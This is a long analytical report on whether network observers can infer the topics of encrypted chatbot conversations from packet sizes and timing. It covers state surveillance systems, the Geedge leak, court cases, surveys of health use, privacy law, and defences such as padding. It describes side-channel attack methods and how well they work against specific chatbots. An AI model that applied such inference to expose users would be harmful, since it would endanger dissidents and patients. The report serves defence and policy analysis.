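Russia requires internet providers to connect their networks to SORM, a system that gives the security services direct access to traffic. Laws passed in 2016 also make providers store the content of communications for up to six months and metadata for up to three years. The security services can't read stored traffic that is encrypted, but a full copy would preserve the size of every packet, and possibly the timing. Russia may therefore hold more of what a topic detector needs than Britain does, though there is no public evidence that it uses the recordings to detect topics. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls separate equipment in providers' networks that blocks websites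 and VPNs.

China's Great Firewall is a collection of filtering systems run by several organisations. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, tested it from Guangzhou and Nanjing, where it sends a false reply when a device looks up a forbidden site name. To do this, it must read the names in unencrypted lookups. Tests like this show what the firewall blocks, but not what it stores.

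### The Geedge files

In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files leaked from Geedge Networks, a company that sells filtering equipment, and from the MESA Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed more than 100,000 of the documents, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify.

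Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is a device that sits in the path of a country's traffic. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, got a copy running from the leaked code and found signs of similar equipment in the Great Firewall. According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, this equipment is one of the firewall's three known filtering systems. The leaked files are therefore evidence about China as well as Geedge's foreign customers.

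According to *Exporting the Great Firewall* in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the gateway can copy unencrypted pages, passwords and attachments. In encrypted traffic, it uses machine learning to recognise VPNs and other tools for getting round censorship. A linked database stores the results, and operators can look up where a mobile user is and whether they have a VPN on. Lantern (2026), which makes one such circumvention tool, found leaked code that matches a network session to the subscriber's phone number. If such a system flagged a conversation, the operator would in most cases also have the subscriber's name.

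In the leak, Sheffey and colleagues also found long lists of site names that seem to come from taps on networks in Ethiopia and possibly Xinjiang. Two of the Ethiopian files, judging by their names, hold the 1.2 million and 2 million most common site names. The researchers found few lists of what particular governments had chosen to block, probably because Geedge treated those as customers' data.

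In Myanmar, the campaign group Justice For Myanmar reported that the gateway was running in 26 data centres and covered 33.4 million users, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*. Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship* (2024) had earlier described leaked documents according to which the system could intercept and decrypt web traffic. As with the company laptops described earlier, decryption would normally work only on devices that trust a certificate the state controls. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Frontiir, an internet provider with European investors, had Geedge hardware in its data centres but denied helping with surveillance.

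Sources disagree about whether data collected abroad also reaches China. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that Geedge's staff keep access to it because parts of the system are in China. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, consider such access a realistic worry but write that the documents don't show it. If it does happen, a Pakistani user's metadata may be available to two governments.

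The table compares the main systems.

| System | Site names | Packet patterns | Content | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British internet connection records | Yes | Not in the official description | No | Up to 12 months |
| Pakistan's LIMS | Yes | Unclear | Calls, texts and unencrypted pages | Unclear |
| Russia's SORM and storage laws | Yes | Sizes survive in stored traffic | Yes, but encrypted text stays unreadable | Content up to six months, metadata up to three years |
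| Geedge's gateway | Yes | Yes, to recognise VPNs | Unencrypted pages | Yes, period unclear |

Of these, Geedge's gateway is the most similar to the chatbot experiments, because it already classifies encrypted traffic by its patterns. But recognising a VPN is much easier than recognising a topic. The published analyses of the leak don't appear to describe stored records of packet sizes and times for each conversation.

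### Has a state done this to chatbots?

There seems to be no public evidence that any state has inferred the topics of chatbot conversations from encrypted traffic. McDonald and Bar Or warn that oppressive governments could look for conversations about protests, banned material, elections or journalism, but they report no case of this. Their announcement claims that a government agency could "reliably identify" people who ask about political dissent. That goes beyond their experiment, which tested only questions about money laundering.

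Chinese police researchers study the underlying methods. *基于机器学习的加密流量分析方法综述*, by Tong, Yang and colleagues (2024), reviews machine-learning methods for classifying encrypted traffic. The team came from China's police university and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a ministry programme helped fund the work. This is evidence of interest, but academics in many countries publish similar reviews.

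Benson and Goldstein found in the leaked files that Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine location histories, social ties, browsing activity and other metadata into profiles of people the state considered "harmful", to predict what they would do. In the 2024 documents, the most recent in the leak, a shortage of computer chips seems to have pushed the team towards simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein, who use the case to argue for export controls on chips, acknowledge that the systems' real abilities are unclear.

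None of this is strong evidence that states don't monitor chatbot traffic, since an AI provider can't detect when someone records its traffic. If police use a detector to decide whom to watch, and then find what they need on the person's phone, only the phone has to appear in the court file. The Geedge documents also predate Whisper Leak by at least ten months.

How much the silence should count depends on how likely such a programme would be to come to light. Let p be someone's initial estimate of the probability that a state does this, and q the probability that the public would have heard about it by now. After hearing nothing, the estimate should fall to

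p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Someone who starts with a 30 percent estimate that such surveillance is happening, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that news of it would have got out, should lower the estimate to 8 percent if no news has appeared. If the chance of news getting out is only 10 percent, the estimate falls only to 28 percent. A low chance seems more realistic, because the MESA Lab dates from 2012 and outsiders didn't get its internal files until 2025.

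States usually have easier ways to find out what someone asked a chatbot, which is a better reason to doubt that the practice is common.

### Easier ways to get the conversation

An AI provider may hold the full text of a conversation, so an order to the company can produce a person's exact words, including words written months before the person came under suspicion. Traffic analysis gives at best a probable topic, and only if somebody recorded the traffic at the time.

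An order to hand over data works only if the company has to obey it, and a state has the most power over services based in its own territory. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites China's sweeping national security and intelligence laws as a reason officials could reach Geedge's data, and Chinese AI providers are subject to the same laws. The lack of padding in DeepSeek's chatbot therefore makes little difference to what the Chinese state can learn about a user in China. It matters more to a user in Pakistan, whose government has no such power over DeepSeek but can record traffic on Pakistani networks.

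Police can also seize a phone and read the chat history in the app. This needs physical access and lets the person know they are under suspicion, but it may also reveal their contacts and messages, which traffic analysis can't.

Alternatively, a state can keep people away from foreign chatbots. China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't offer it there or in Russia, so users in both countries generally need a VPN. The state can then look for VPN use instead of analysing the conversation. The Geedge files include a list of NordVPN's servers and addresses used by Psiphon, a tool for getting round censorship. In Pakistan, Geedge's equipment forms a national firewall that can block VPNs. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a VPN to users worried about Whisper Leak. This is sensible advice in a café or an ordinary workplace, but a VPN may draw attention to the user in a country where operators can see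 who is using one.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which hides the site's name, poses a similar problem. Lantern found that Geedge's gateway records whether a connection uses ECH, but browsers also send dummy ECH fields, so the record doesn't reliably show who is hiding something. A state that blocked every connection with the field would break normal browsing. Russia instead targeted Cloudflare's version. In November 2024, connections that used it began to fail there, and Roskomnadzor advised website owners to turn the feature off.

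Topic detection would therefore add the most when a person uses a foreign chatbot that the state hasn't blocked, the AI provider would refuse the state's orders, and the police don't have the person's phone. Pakistan seems to be such a place, because LIMS shows its operators only the name of the service for encrypted sites.

Exiles' traffic doesn't usually cross their home country's networks, so their home state mostly can't observe it, but it has other ways to watch them. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises a report on operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026. State-linked groups, contractors and spyware companies had used Claude to build and run surveillance, some of which targeted dissidents and communities living abroad. Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, describes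 such operations around the world. AI could also make traffic data more useful to states by reducing the work of sorting through it.

### How conversations have reached police and courts

In the documented cases, police and courts obtained the text of the conversations rather than inferring their content from network traffic. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years in which chatbot conversations served as evidence. Prosecutors, lawyers and judges used them in criminal and civil cases.

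Courts sometimes get the text of a conversation from the user. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over notes for his defence that he had drafted with Claude. Someone who writes such notes for a lawyer can usually keep them confidential. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that people also discuss health and emotional problems with chatbots, in conversations that may feel more private than they are.

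Sometimes the AI provider contacts the police itself. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Kresak, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman after an AI company reported a conversation in which she threatened to shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The article, from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, is a weaker source than a court record.

A third party's lawsuit can also expose a private conversation. An 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, and families of the victims sued OpenAI in California. Lee (2026) writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker in June 2025 for violent content, but a second account stayed active. OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs secret, citing the police investigation and a US law that restricts companies from disclosing users'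 communications, but the judge refused. Lee, a lawyer, concludes that companies can disclose conversations at their own discretion, which seems too strong given the law OpenAI cited.

These cases come from countries with fairly open courts and an active press, and most concern violence or fraud. They provide little evidence of how often police in Russia or Myanmar read dissidents' conversations. They do suggest that investigators can often get a conversation once they know whose it is, and a topic detector could help them decide where to look.

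### What a flag would mean for a dissident

Suppose a state uses the detector discussed earlier to watch for a forbidden topic, and it wrongly flags about 430 conversations for every 20 it flags correctly. No fair court would convict anyone on that basis, but an investigator might still find it useful. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, checking 450 at random would give about a 4 percent chance of finding even one, while checking 450 flagged conversations would find about 20.

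The value of a flag also depends on what the police already believe. Written as odds, the rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

This detector catches 20 percent of conversations on the topic and falsely flags one in 2,343 others, so a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is on the topic by about 470. If the police have no reason to suspect someone, a flag raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 4.5 percent. If they already thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that a particular activist's conversation was on the topic, the same flag raises it to 96 percent. This assumes that the detector falsely flags activists' conversations no more often than everyone else's, which may not be true for a lawyer who defends members of banned groups.

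The detector is much worse at clearing innocent suspects. If it doesn't flag the activist's conversation, the probability that the conversation was on the topic falls only from 5 percent to 4 percent, because the detector misses four in five such conversations.

For the 430 people flagged by mistake, the harm depends on what the state does next. It might only add a note to a file, or it might question them, search their phones or talk to their employers. They would probably never learn why, so they could not challenge the mistake. Benson and Goldstein similarly argue that predictive profiles can harm innocent people even if the predictions are poor.

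The state may not notice its mistakes either. In a country with broad laws against speech, the police can often find something illegal if they search enough phones. A detector that picked people at random would still lead to some arrests, and officials might take these as proof that it worked.

Surveillance also affects people who never used a chatbot. A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, the authorities went to people he had spoken to and asked why he had called. This was probably phone surveillance, but officials could follow up a flagged chatbot conversation in the same way.

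### Laws against looking

In some countries, searching for banned material is itself an offence. Since 1 September 2025, Russia has fined people who deliberately search online for material on an official list of "extremist" works. Meduza's *Putin signs law penalizing online searches for content deemed extremist* (2025) puts the fine at 3,000 to 5,000 rubles, or about $37 to $62, and reports that the law also covers searches made through a VPN. *Expansion of anti-extremism and anti-terrorism legislation*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that a memoir by opposition leader Alexei Navalny was added to the list in July 2025. Boris Nadezhdin, a politician whom the electoral commission barred from the 2024 presidential race, told German broadcaster DW that the law was "close to thoughtcrime".

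Sergei Glukhikh, a 20-year-old from the Sverdlovsk region, was apparently the first person taken to court under the law. According to Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025), his internet provider had reported him to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined for Googling 'Extremist' Content* (2025) reports that the court fined him less than $40.

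If that account is right, the case is a rare example of an internet provider reporting a customer for something he looked up, but it is not evidence of topic detection. An internet provider normally can't read the words of an encrypted search, so a report based on network data would more likely rest on the names of the sites a person visited or on an unencrypted page. Visible site names are therefore a more immediate danger to a Russian reader than the timing of a chatbot's answer.

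The authorities have rarely used the law, as far as is publicly known. The news site Caucasian Knot has counted five cases, two of them in Chechnya. In one of the Chechen cases, a court fined a 22-year-old in September 2026. Caucasian Knot reports that what prompted the case is unknown, so the case doesn't show how the police find people.

It is unclear whether asking a chatbot about Navalny's memoir would count as searching for it. A topic flag alone would make a weak case, because the law requires intent and a detector can't identify which book someone asked about. The police might still use the flag as a reason to look at the person's phone. Russian law also treats using a VPN as an aggravating circumstance when someone commits a crime, so a user who tries to hide a conversation from the network may face a heavier penalty if the police find it.

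### Self-censorship

People who believe they are being watched can change their behaviour, whether or not the surveillance works. The Pakistani journalist said he sometimes goes months without speaking to his family because he fears the authorities will target them. He believed the state monitored all his calls and emails, and he had seen it question his contacts. One interview can't show how common such behaviour is.

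The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and few readers can have had reason to think the government was interested in them personally. Fear of surveillance therefore seems able to deter lawful reading even in countries with independent courts.

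The effect could be stronger for chatbots, because people have to put their questions into words and often include personal details. It could also be weaker, since many people treat a chatbot as a confidant and may not think about the network. A dissident who does think about it might stop asking about legal rights, safe ways to protest or how to help a detained relative. This could happen even if no state had built a topic detector, and exaggerated claims about what traffic analysis can do could make it more likely.

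## Surveys and law on health questions

Unlike dissidents, patients usually ask about a legal subject, and they may want to hide it from an employer or someone in the same house. Health questions are also much more common than questions about any forbidden topic, and a detector's flags are right more often when the topic is common. How many people ask chatbots about health therefore affects how much an observer could learn.

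### What people tell pollsters

In surveys, between a fifth and a third of American adults report using AI for health, depending largely on the question. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports a Pew Research Center survey about getting health information from chatbots "at least sometimes". HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) covers a survey by West Health and Gallup. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, asked about use in the past year, and a later KFF poll (2026) asked about monthly use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) describes the newest Pew survey, which listed eight health reasons for using a chatbot and counted anyone who chose at least one.

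| Survey of US adults | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 5,111 people | October 2025 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health and Gallup, over 5,500 | October–December 2025 | Uses AI for physical or mental health information | One in four |
| KFF, 1,343 | February–March 2026 | Used AI for health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
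| KFF, 2,480 | May 2026 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, 3,488 | June 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Use of AI for health information is growing. KFF put monthly use at 17 percent in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases were among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

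OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that three in five American adults had used AI for their health in the past three months, nearly double the other figures. But Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the underlying survey as one of ChatGPT users, which would explain the difference.

KFF found that 16 percent of adults, and 28 percent of those under 30, had asked AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Uninsured people were about twice as likely as insured people to have done so. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a narrower question in a February survey of 5,119 adults and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support.

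Neither KFF nor Pew published separate figures for sexuality, pregnancy or drugs. The closest figure is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which gives the wording and full results of the June survey. Among people who use chatbots, 35 percent (18 percent of all adults) said they used them for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. These people have the most to lose if someone guesses the subject.

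### What the logs show

Counts from logs don't depend on people's memory or honesty, but they vary with what the researchers count as health. OpenAI reports that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, a category that includes insurance and billing. One in four of its 800 million regular users sends such a message each week, and more than 40 million people do so each day.

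Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, counted conversations instead of messages. They used a language model to look for personal health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found some in 21 percent of them. Their definition was broad. In the largest group, people gave their age, sex or occupation as background to a health or fitness question, and the next largest group concerned diet, exercise and sleep.

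In about 8 percent of the health conversations, or one in 58 of all conversations, users mainly disclosed something about mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or drug use. Each conversation went into only one category, so the true share may be higher. The donors were volunteers from an online work platform. Two-thirds were men, but women shared health information more often. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on the same pool of donated histories, so it is not an independent check on these figures.

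Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an even narrower measure, counting only conversations in which people sought advice about what to do in their own lives. It found about 38,000 of these in a sample of conversations from about 639,000 Claude users in March and April 2026, and 27 percent of them concerned health and wellness. Those health conversations made up about 1.6 percent of the sample, a figure that excludes people who only wanted information.

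Even one conversation in 58 is a high base rate for a detector, about 170 times the rate McDonald and Bar Or assumed for a rare topic. If a detector caught 20 percent of these conversations and wrongly flagged one in 2,343 others, about 89 percent of its flags would be correct. But nobody has built such a detector for sensitive health questions, and a category that runs from depression to drug use would probably be much harder to recognise than one question about money laundering. If the detector caught the same share but wrongly flagged one in 100 other conversations, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

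Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. Questions about symptoms and emotional problems became more common in the evening and at night, and personal questions came disproportionately from phones. Many of these people are presumably on their home Wi-Fi, so whoever runs the router is a possible observer. OpenAI's similar finding, that seven in ten American health conversations happen outside clinic hours, is weaker evidence because it defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, and an even spread over the day would put 63 percent outside them.

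In the Copilot data, one in seven questions about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, parent or partner, so an observer who correctly identified the topic could still be wrong about who was ill.

### What users think others can see

No published survey seems to have asked chatbot users what someone on the network could infer. KFF found that 77 percent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41 percent of those who used AI for health had uploaded medical information, such as test results. Of those who had, 65 percent were concerned about its privacy and a quarter were very concerned.

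Kikuchi and colleagues report that 29 percent of chatbot health users surveyed by Pew would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42 percent somewhat comfortable, and 26 percent not too or not at all comfortable. The Pew and KFF polls both asked about giving information to an AI tool, so they can't show whether people know that others can see the traffic. KFF also found that 36 percent of AI health users said a major reason they used AI was that they could look things up privately.

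Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Participants commonly believed that their data went to the AI company, to third parties for profit, and to the government or police. The paper's summary of these beliefs doesn't include internet providers, employers or whoever runs the home router.

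Some participants used private browsing or meant to. Private browsing stops a browser from keeping a history but doesn't change what a network observer can record. Participants' concern about privacy also didn't closely match their legal risk. A woman in Indiana who had asked about access to abortion clinics rated her privacy concern at 1 out of 10, while a participant in California who had asked about perimenopause rated theirs at 9. Eighteen interviews can't show how common such views are, but they suggest that people think mainly about who receives the text.

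### Who might want to know

Internet providers are the best-documented commercial observers. In October 2021, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on six of them, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, that together held about 98 percent of the American mobile market. Several combined customers' browsing data with data from their other products to target advertising. Some grouped people by race or sexual orientation, and the staff listed advertising categories that included "pro-choice" and "seeking medical care". Several promised not to sell personal data but let others use it in ways customers were unlikely to expect.

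This shows that internet providers had a commercial reason to infer sensitive facts and that some acted on it. It isn't evidence that any of them analysed packet sizes to find the subject of a conversation. An advertiser gains little from knowing that a customer uses ChatGPT, compared with knowing that they visited a fertility clinic's website.

The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the pregnancy app Ovia sold employers combined, anonymised data about staff who used it. Managers could see, for instance, how many workers had high-risk pregnancies, which in a small firm might be enough to guess who they were. But the data came from the app, and so far it is only a fear that an employer might infer a pregnancy from chatbot traffic.

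The evidence suggests that partners use simpler methods. Freed and colleagues studied abuse survivors in New York and the professionals who help them, and reported in 2018 that abusers mostly got access by owning the account, knowing the password or picking up the phone. Some home routers list the sites that each device contacts, and reading that list takes no more skill. There appears to be no documented case of a partner running a topic detector.

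Prosecutors have used people's digital records in abortion cases. In Nebraska in 2022, Meta gave police Facebook messages between a mother and her teenage daughter in response to a warrant. But most cases begin with a report from another person. If/When/How, a legal advocacy group, found 61 cases between 2000 and 2020 in which American authorities investigated or arrested someone for allegedly ending their own pregnancy or helping another person to do so. Health and social workers had reported 45 percent of them and acquaintances 26 percent.

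Police in some countries also pursue gay and transgender people, sometimes under vague morality laws where no law bans gay sex outright. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that security forces in Egypt, Jordan and other countries had trapped people through dating apps and social media and then searched their phones. None of these accounts describes police inferring a health or sexual matter from encrypted traffic. As with dissidents, an order to the AI provider would give police the actual words of the conversations.

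### European law on inferences

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications or the related traffic data without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. Internet providers must erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry the message, although they may keep what they need for billing and may use it for marketing if the customer consents. An internet provider that recorded packet sizes to guess what a customer had asked a chatbot would almost certainly break these rules.

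The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It is harder to say whether this rule covers health information that is only inferred from other data. In C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

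Two later rulings make the principle more relevant to traffic analysis. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data even without a prescription, and even though the customer may be buying for someone else. A certain degree of probability that the information concerns the customer is enough. A detector's results are also probabilistic, so a false flag that marked a customer as probably pregnant would very likely be health data too.

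It is less clear whether the recordings are health data before anyone analyses them. If every record from which someone could deduce an illness were sensitive, the category would include most internet traffic. There is a stronger case for treating the name of a pregnancy app as health data than the packet sizes of a general chatbot, because people can make the deduction without special tools. No court appears to have ruled on encrypted chatbot traffic.

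The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it probably doesn't cover a partner who monitors the home router, though national laws on interception or stalking may apply. States can also make exceptions to the ePrivacy rules for criminal investigations and national security, within limits set by the Court.

The 2002 directive still applies because the Commission abandoned its long-delayed replacement in 2025. That November, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited special protection to data that directly reveal sensitive facts, undoing much of the ruling in C-184/20, but the Commission left that change out of the published proposal.

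### American law on inferences

In the United States, the rules depend mainly on who holds the data. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle records for them. It doesn't bind internet providers, and it doesn't normally cover questions people ask a general chatbot. Kaleva and colleagues cite an earlier study of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, in which participants often assumed that HIPAA applied. In 2024 the government added protection for records of lawful reproductive care, which would not have covered chatbots, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down in June 2025.

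In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a much stricter rule for internet providers, requiring them to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive information, including health information and browsing history. Congress repealed the rule in 2017, before most of it had taken effect, and the repeal bars the FCC from issuing a substantially similar one without new legislation. The FCC later tried to bring broadband back under telephone-style regulation, which includes duties to protect customers' information, but a federal appeals court rejected this in January 2025.

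That leaves the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It has an easy case against an internet provider that analyses traffic after promising not to, and a harder one against a provider that mentions the practice deep in its terms. Some states go further. Since 2020, Maine has required internet providers to get consent before using or selling browsing history and health information.

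Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, deals most directly with inferences. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data, for example by machine learning, to link a person to a health condition. Companies need consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The Act would seem to cover an internet provider that labelled customers as pregnant based on their chatbot traffic.

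However, the Act exempts government agencies, doesn't protect people acting as employees, and regulates companies and other organisations, not a user's partner. Federal law lets police collect addressing and routing data as it passes through a network if they certify to a court that the data is relevant to an investigation, a much lower standard than a search warrant requires. It is an open question whether a conversation's subject, inferred from packet sizes, still counts as routing data, because the wiretap law defines a communication's contents to include its substance.

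### A pregnancy question on a home network

Suppose a woman shares a flat with a partner who set up the Wi-Fi. She has told nobody that she is pregnant, and she uses her phone to ask an AI assistant whether a medicine is safe in early pregnancy.

If she uses ChatGPT, the partner can see that her phone contacted chatgpt.com, when it did, and how much data came back. The domain name reveals almost nothing about what she asked, since a quarter of regular users ask about healthcare in a given week and nearly all of them also ask about other things. The late hour makes a personal question slightly more likely, but many people also ask for recipes at night.

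To learn more, the partner would need a topic detector for that app. *NetEcho* judged the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots protected in 2025 but did not attack them, and no published study has tried to recognise questions about pregnancy. The risk is greater with DeepSeek's chatbot, because a program in *NetEcho*'s closed-world test recognised the medical subject 98 percent of the time. Even if the partner correctly guessed that the conversation concerned pregnancy, they would not know whether she was asking for herself or for a sister. She is more exposed if she taps a link in the answer, because her phone then contacts that site directly, and the name of a clinic may reveal what the conversation did not.

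Suppose she asks the same question in a small pregnancy app built on another company's model. If the app's address includes its name and the connection doesn't hide it, the partner can identify the app without a detector. The internet provider can see the name too. In the EU, it could not use the name for advertising without consent, but in most American states it is restricted mainly by its own promises. The traffic may also reveal what kind of question she asked. It did so 92 percent of the time in the same test of a chat page built on GPT, but nobody has published such a test on a real pregnancy app.

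The app maker may be a bigger risk than a network observer. In 2023 the FTC took action against Premom, an ovulation-tracking app that had shared users' health information with outside companies without permission. Users had no way to see this sharing from their phones.

In both cases, switching from Wi-Fi to mobile data would take the partner off the network path and put her mobile company in the internet provider's place. The saved conversation and the app's icon would still be on her phone.

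## What AI providers could be expected to do

Most remedies for these leaks depend on the companies that run the chatbots. When Microsoft announced Whisper Leak, it called the problem "primarily an issue for AI providers to address". Cloudflare similarly wrote in 2024 that overseeing the requests to its models made it responsible for their security. Nobody has turned these views into a rule, and no rights group seems to have made detailed demands about chatbot traffic. Most proposals come from the researchers who found the leaks.

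| Proposal | Who put it forward | Who does it now | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad streamed messages | Weiss and colleagues | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral | Slightly more data |
| Protect the connection between an app and its users | *NetEcho* | The GPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots | Changes to chat software |
| Group tokens, or send whole answers | Weiss and colleagues, Wei and colleagues | Anthropic, Google and Alibaba group tokens | Text arrives later |
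| Hide the site's name | Rescorla and colleagues | Some of Cloudflare's customers | Schools and firms lose a way to filter |
| Test defences against current methods and publish the results | Pouryousef and colleagues supply a public benchmark | Microsoft, in part | Collecting test traffic |
| Answer security reports by a deadline | Security researchers, for software in general | Varies by company | Staff time |
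| Tell users what encryption leaves visible | Microsoft | Microsoft, in its announcement | Some users may take fright |

### The price of padding

Sending the extra data that padding adds costs very little, which weakens the objection that padding puts some burden on every user to guard against a kind of surveillance nobody has been caught doing. In Cloudflare's published example, the random text adds about 20 characters to each token, or 12 kilobytes to a 600-token answer and 12 terabytes to a billion such answers. At five cents a gigabyte, a typical bulk price for sending data out of a cloud data centre, those 12 terabytes would cost $600. If the model costs a dollar to run for every million tokens, writing the same billion answers would cost $600,000.

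Padding also doesn't delay the text, so it mainly takes engineering time to change the service and check that customers' software still works. McDonald and Bar Or report that Microsoft fixed the leak even though it rated the severity as only moderate. A company that declines to add padding can't reasonably blame bandwidth. It would have to argue that the risk is too small to justify the work, which is easier to defend for a general chatbot than for a symptom checker.

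A better objection is that padding alone may not achieve much. According to *NetEcho*, an observer could then only count how many tokens arrive together, but that was still enough for the researchers' program to recognise most of DeepSeek's medical conversations. Dummy packets worked only in large numbers. Adding one for every five real packets barely lowered the program's accuracy, while adding one for every real packet cut it to between 12 and 39 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

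Grouping tokens before sending them delays the text rather than adding data. Wei and colleagues propose both padding and grouping, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. The delay shrinks as models get faster, since a group of five tokens takes 250 milliseconds to fill at 20 tokens a second and 50 milliseconds at 100 tokens a second. Some customers do notice, and *NetEcho* cites a developer's complaint that GPT-4o's text arrived from Microsoft's servers in uneven bursts.

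Sending the whole answer at once is the most extreme form of grouping. OpenAI's developer interface does this unless the developer asks for streaming, according to the company's *Streaming API responses*. At 50 tokens a second, a reader would wait 12 seconds for a 600-token answer. Few people would accept that wait for a recipe, but some might when asking about a lump they had found, so a chatbot could offer whole answers as a setting.

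Most people never look for a setting that turns off streaming, and the ones who do would stand out. An observer can see that an answer arrived all at once, so if only worried people turned streaming off, the observer could pick out their conversations for a closer look. A default that covers everyone avoids this problem.

### Apps built on another company's model

Even if an AI provider pads its messages well, users of a symptom-checker app can still be exposed, because the app maker's server strips the padding before passing the answer on. *NetEcho* recommends that designers of streaming formats build in padding from the start. It also suggests a security toolkit, modelled on Private Cloud Compute, that could become a standard part of AI apps. Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for running AI on servers that Apple itself can't look into.

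Changing the format would be difficult because so much existing software expects the current one. But most developer interfaces follow OpenAI's format, so a change to it would probably spread.

Providers could also pad messages without changing the format. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the encryption protocol, lets the sender add padding to any encrypted message, and the receiving software removes it before passing the text to the app. OpenSSL has supported this since 2018, but a server adds padding only if its operator sets a rule for it, and the standard doesn't specify which rule to use. An app maker could therefore hide message sizes on the last connection without changing its chat page, but an observer could still see the timing of the messages.

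Having software tools add padding automatically seems to be the most useful of the proposals for people with health questions, and the one the fewest companies have adopted. Researchers can write to the security teams at the big AI providers, but a small firm with a pregnancy app may never have heard of the problem. It will probably use padding only if its tools add it by default.

### Hiding the name of the service

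The case for Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is strongest for specialised apps, because a server name that mentions pregnancy or HIV reveals the subject. Censors also use exposed names, and Bortzmeyer (2026), in *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, gives Russia as an example.

Some networks read site names for reasons other than censorship. Campling and colleagues, who include a member of the UK Safer Internet Centre, describe what schools, companies and public networks lose when they can no longer see those names, including content filters and ways of detecting attacks. A school with a duty to keep young children off certain chatbots has a fair complaint. It can still filter on its own devices or through its own DNS server, but that is harder when pupils bring their own phones.

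Employers have less justification for learning more than the name of the AI service. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that inferring topics from traffic comes "uncomfortably close" to content that a company should not monitor.

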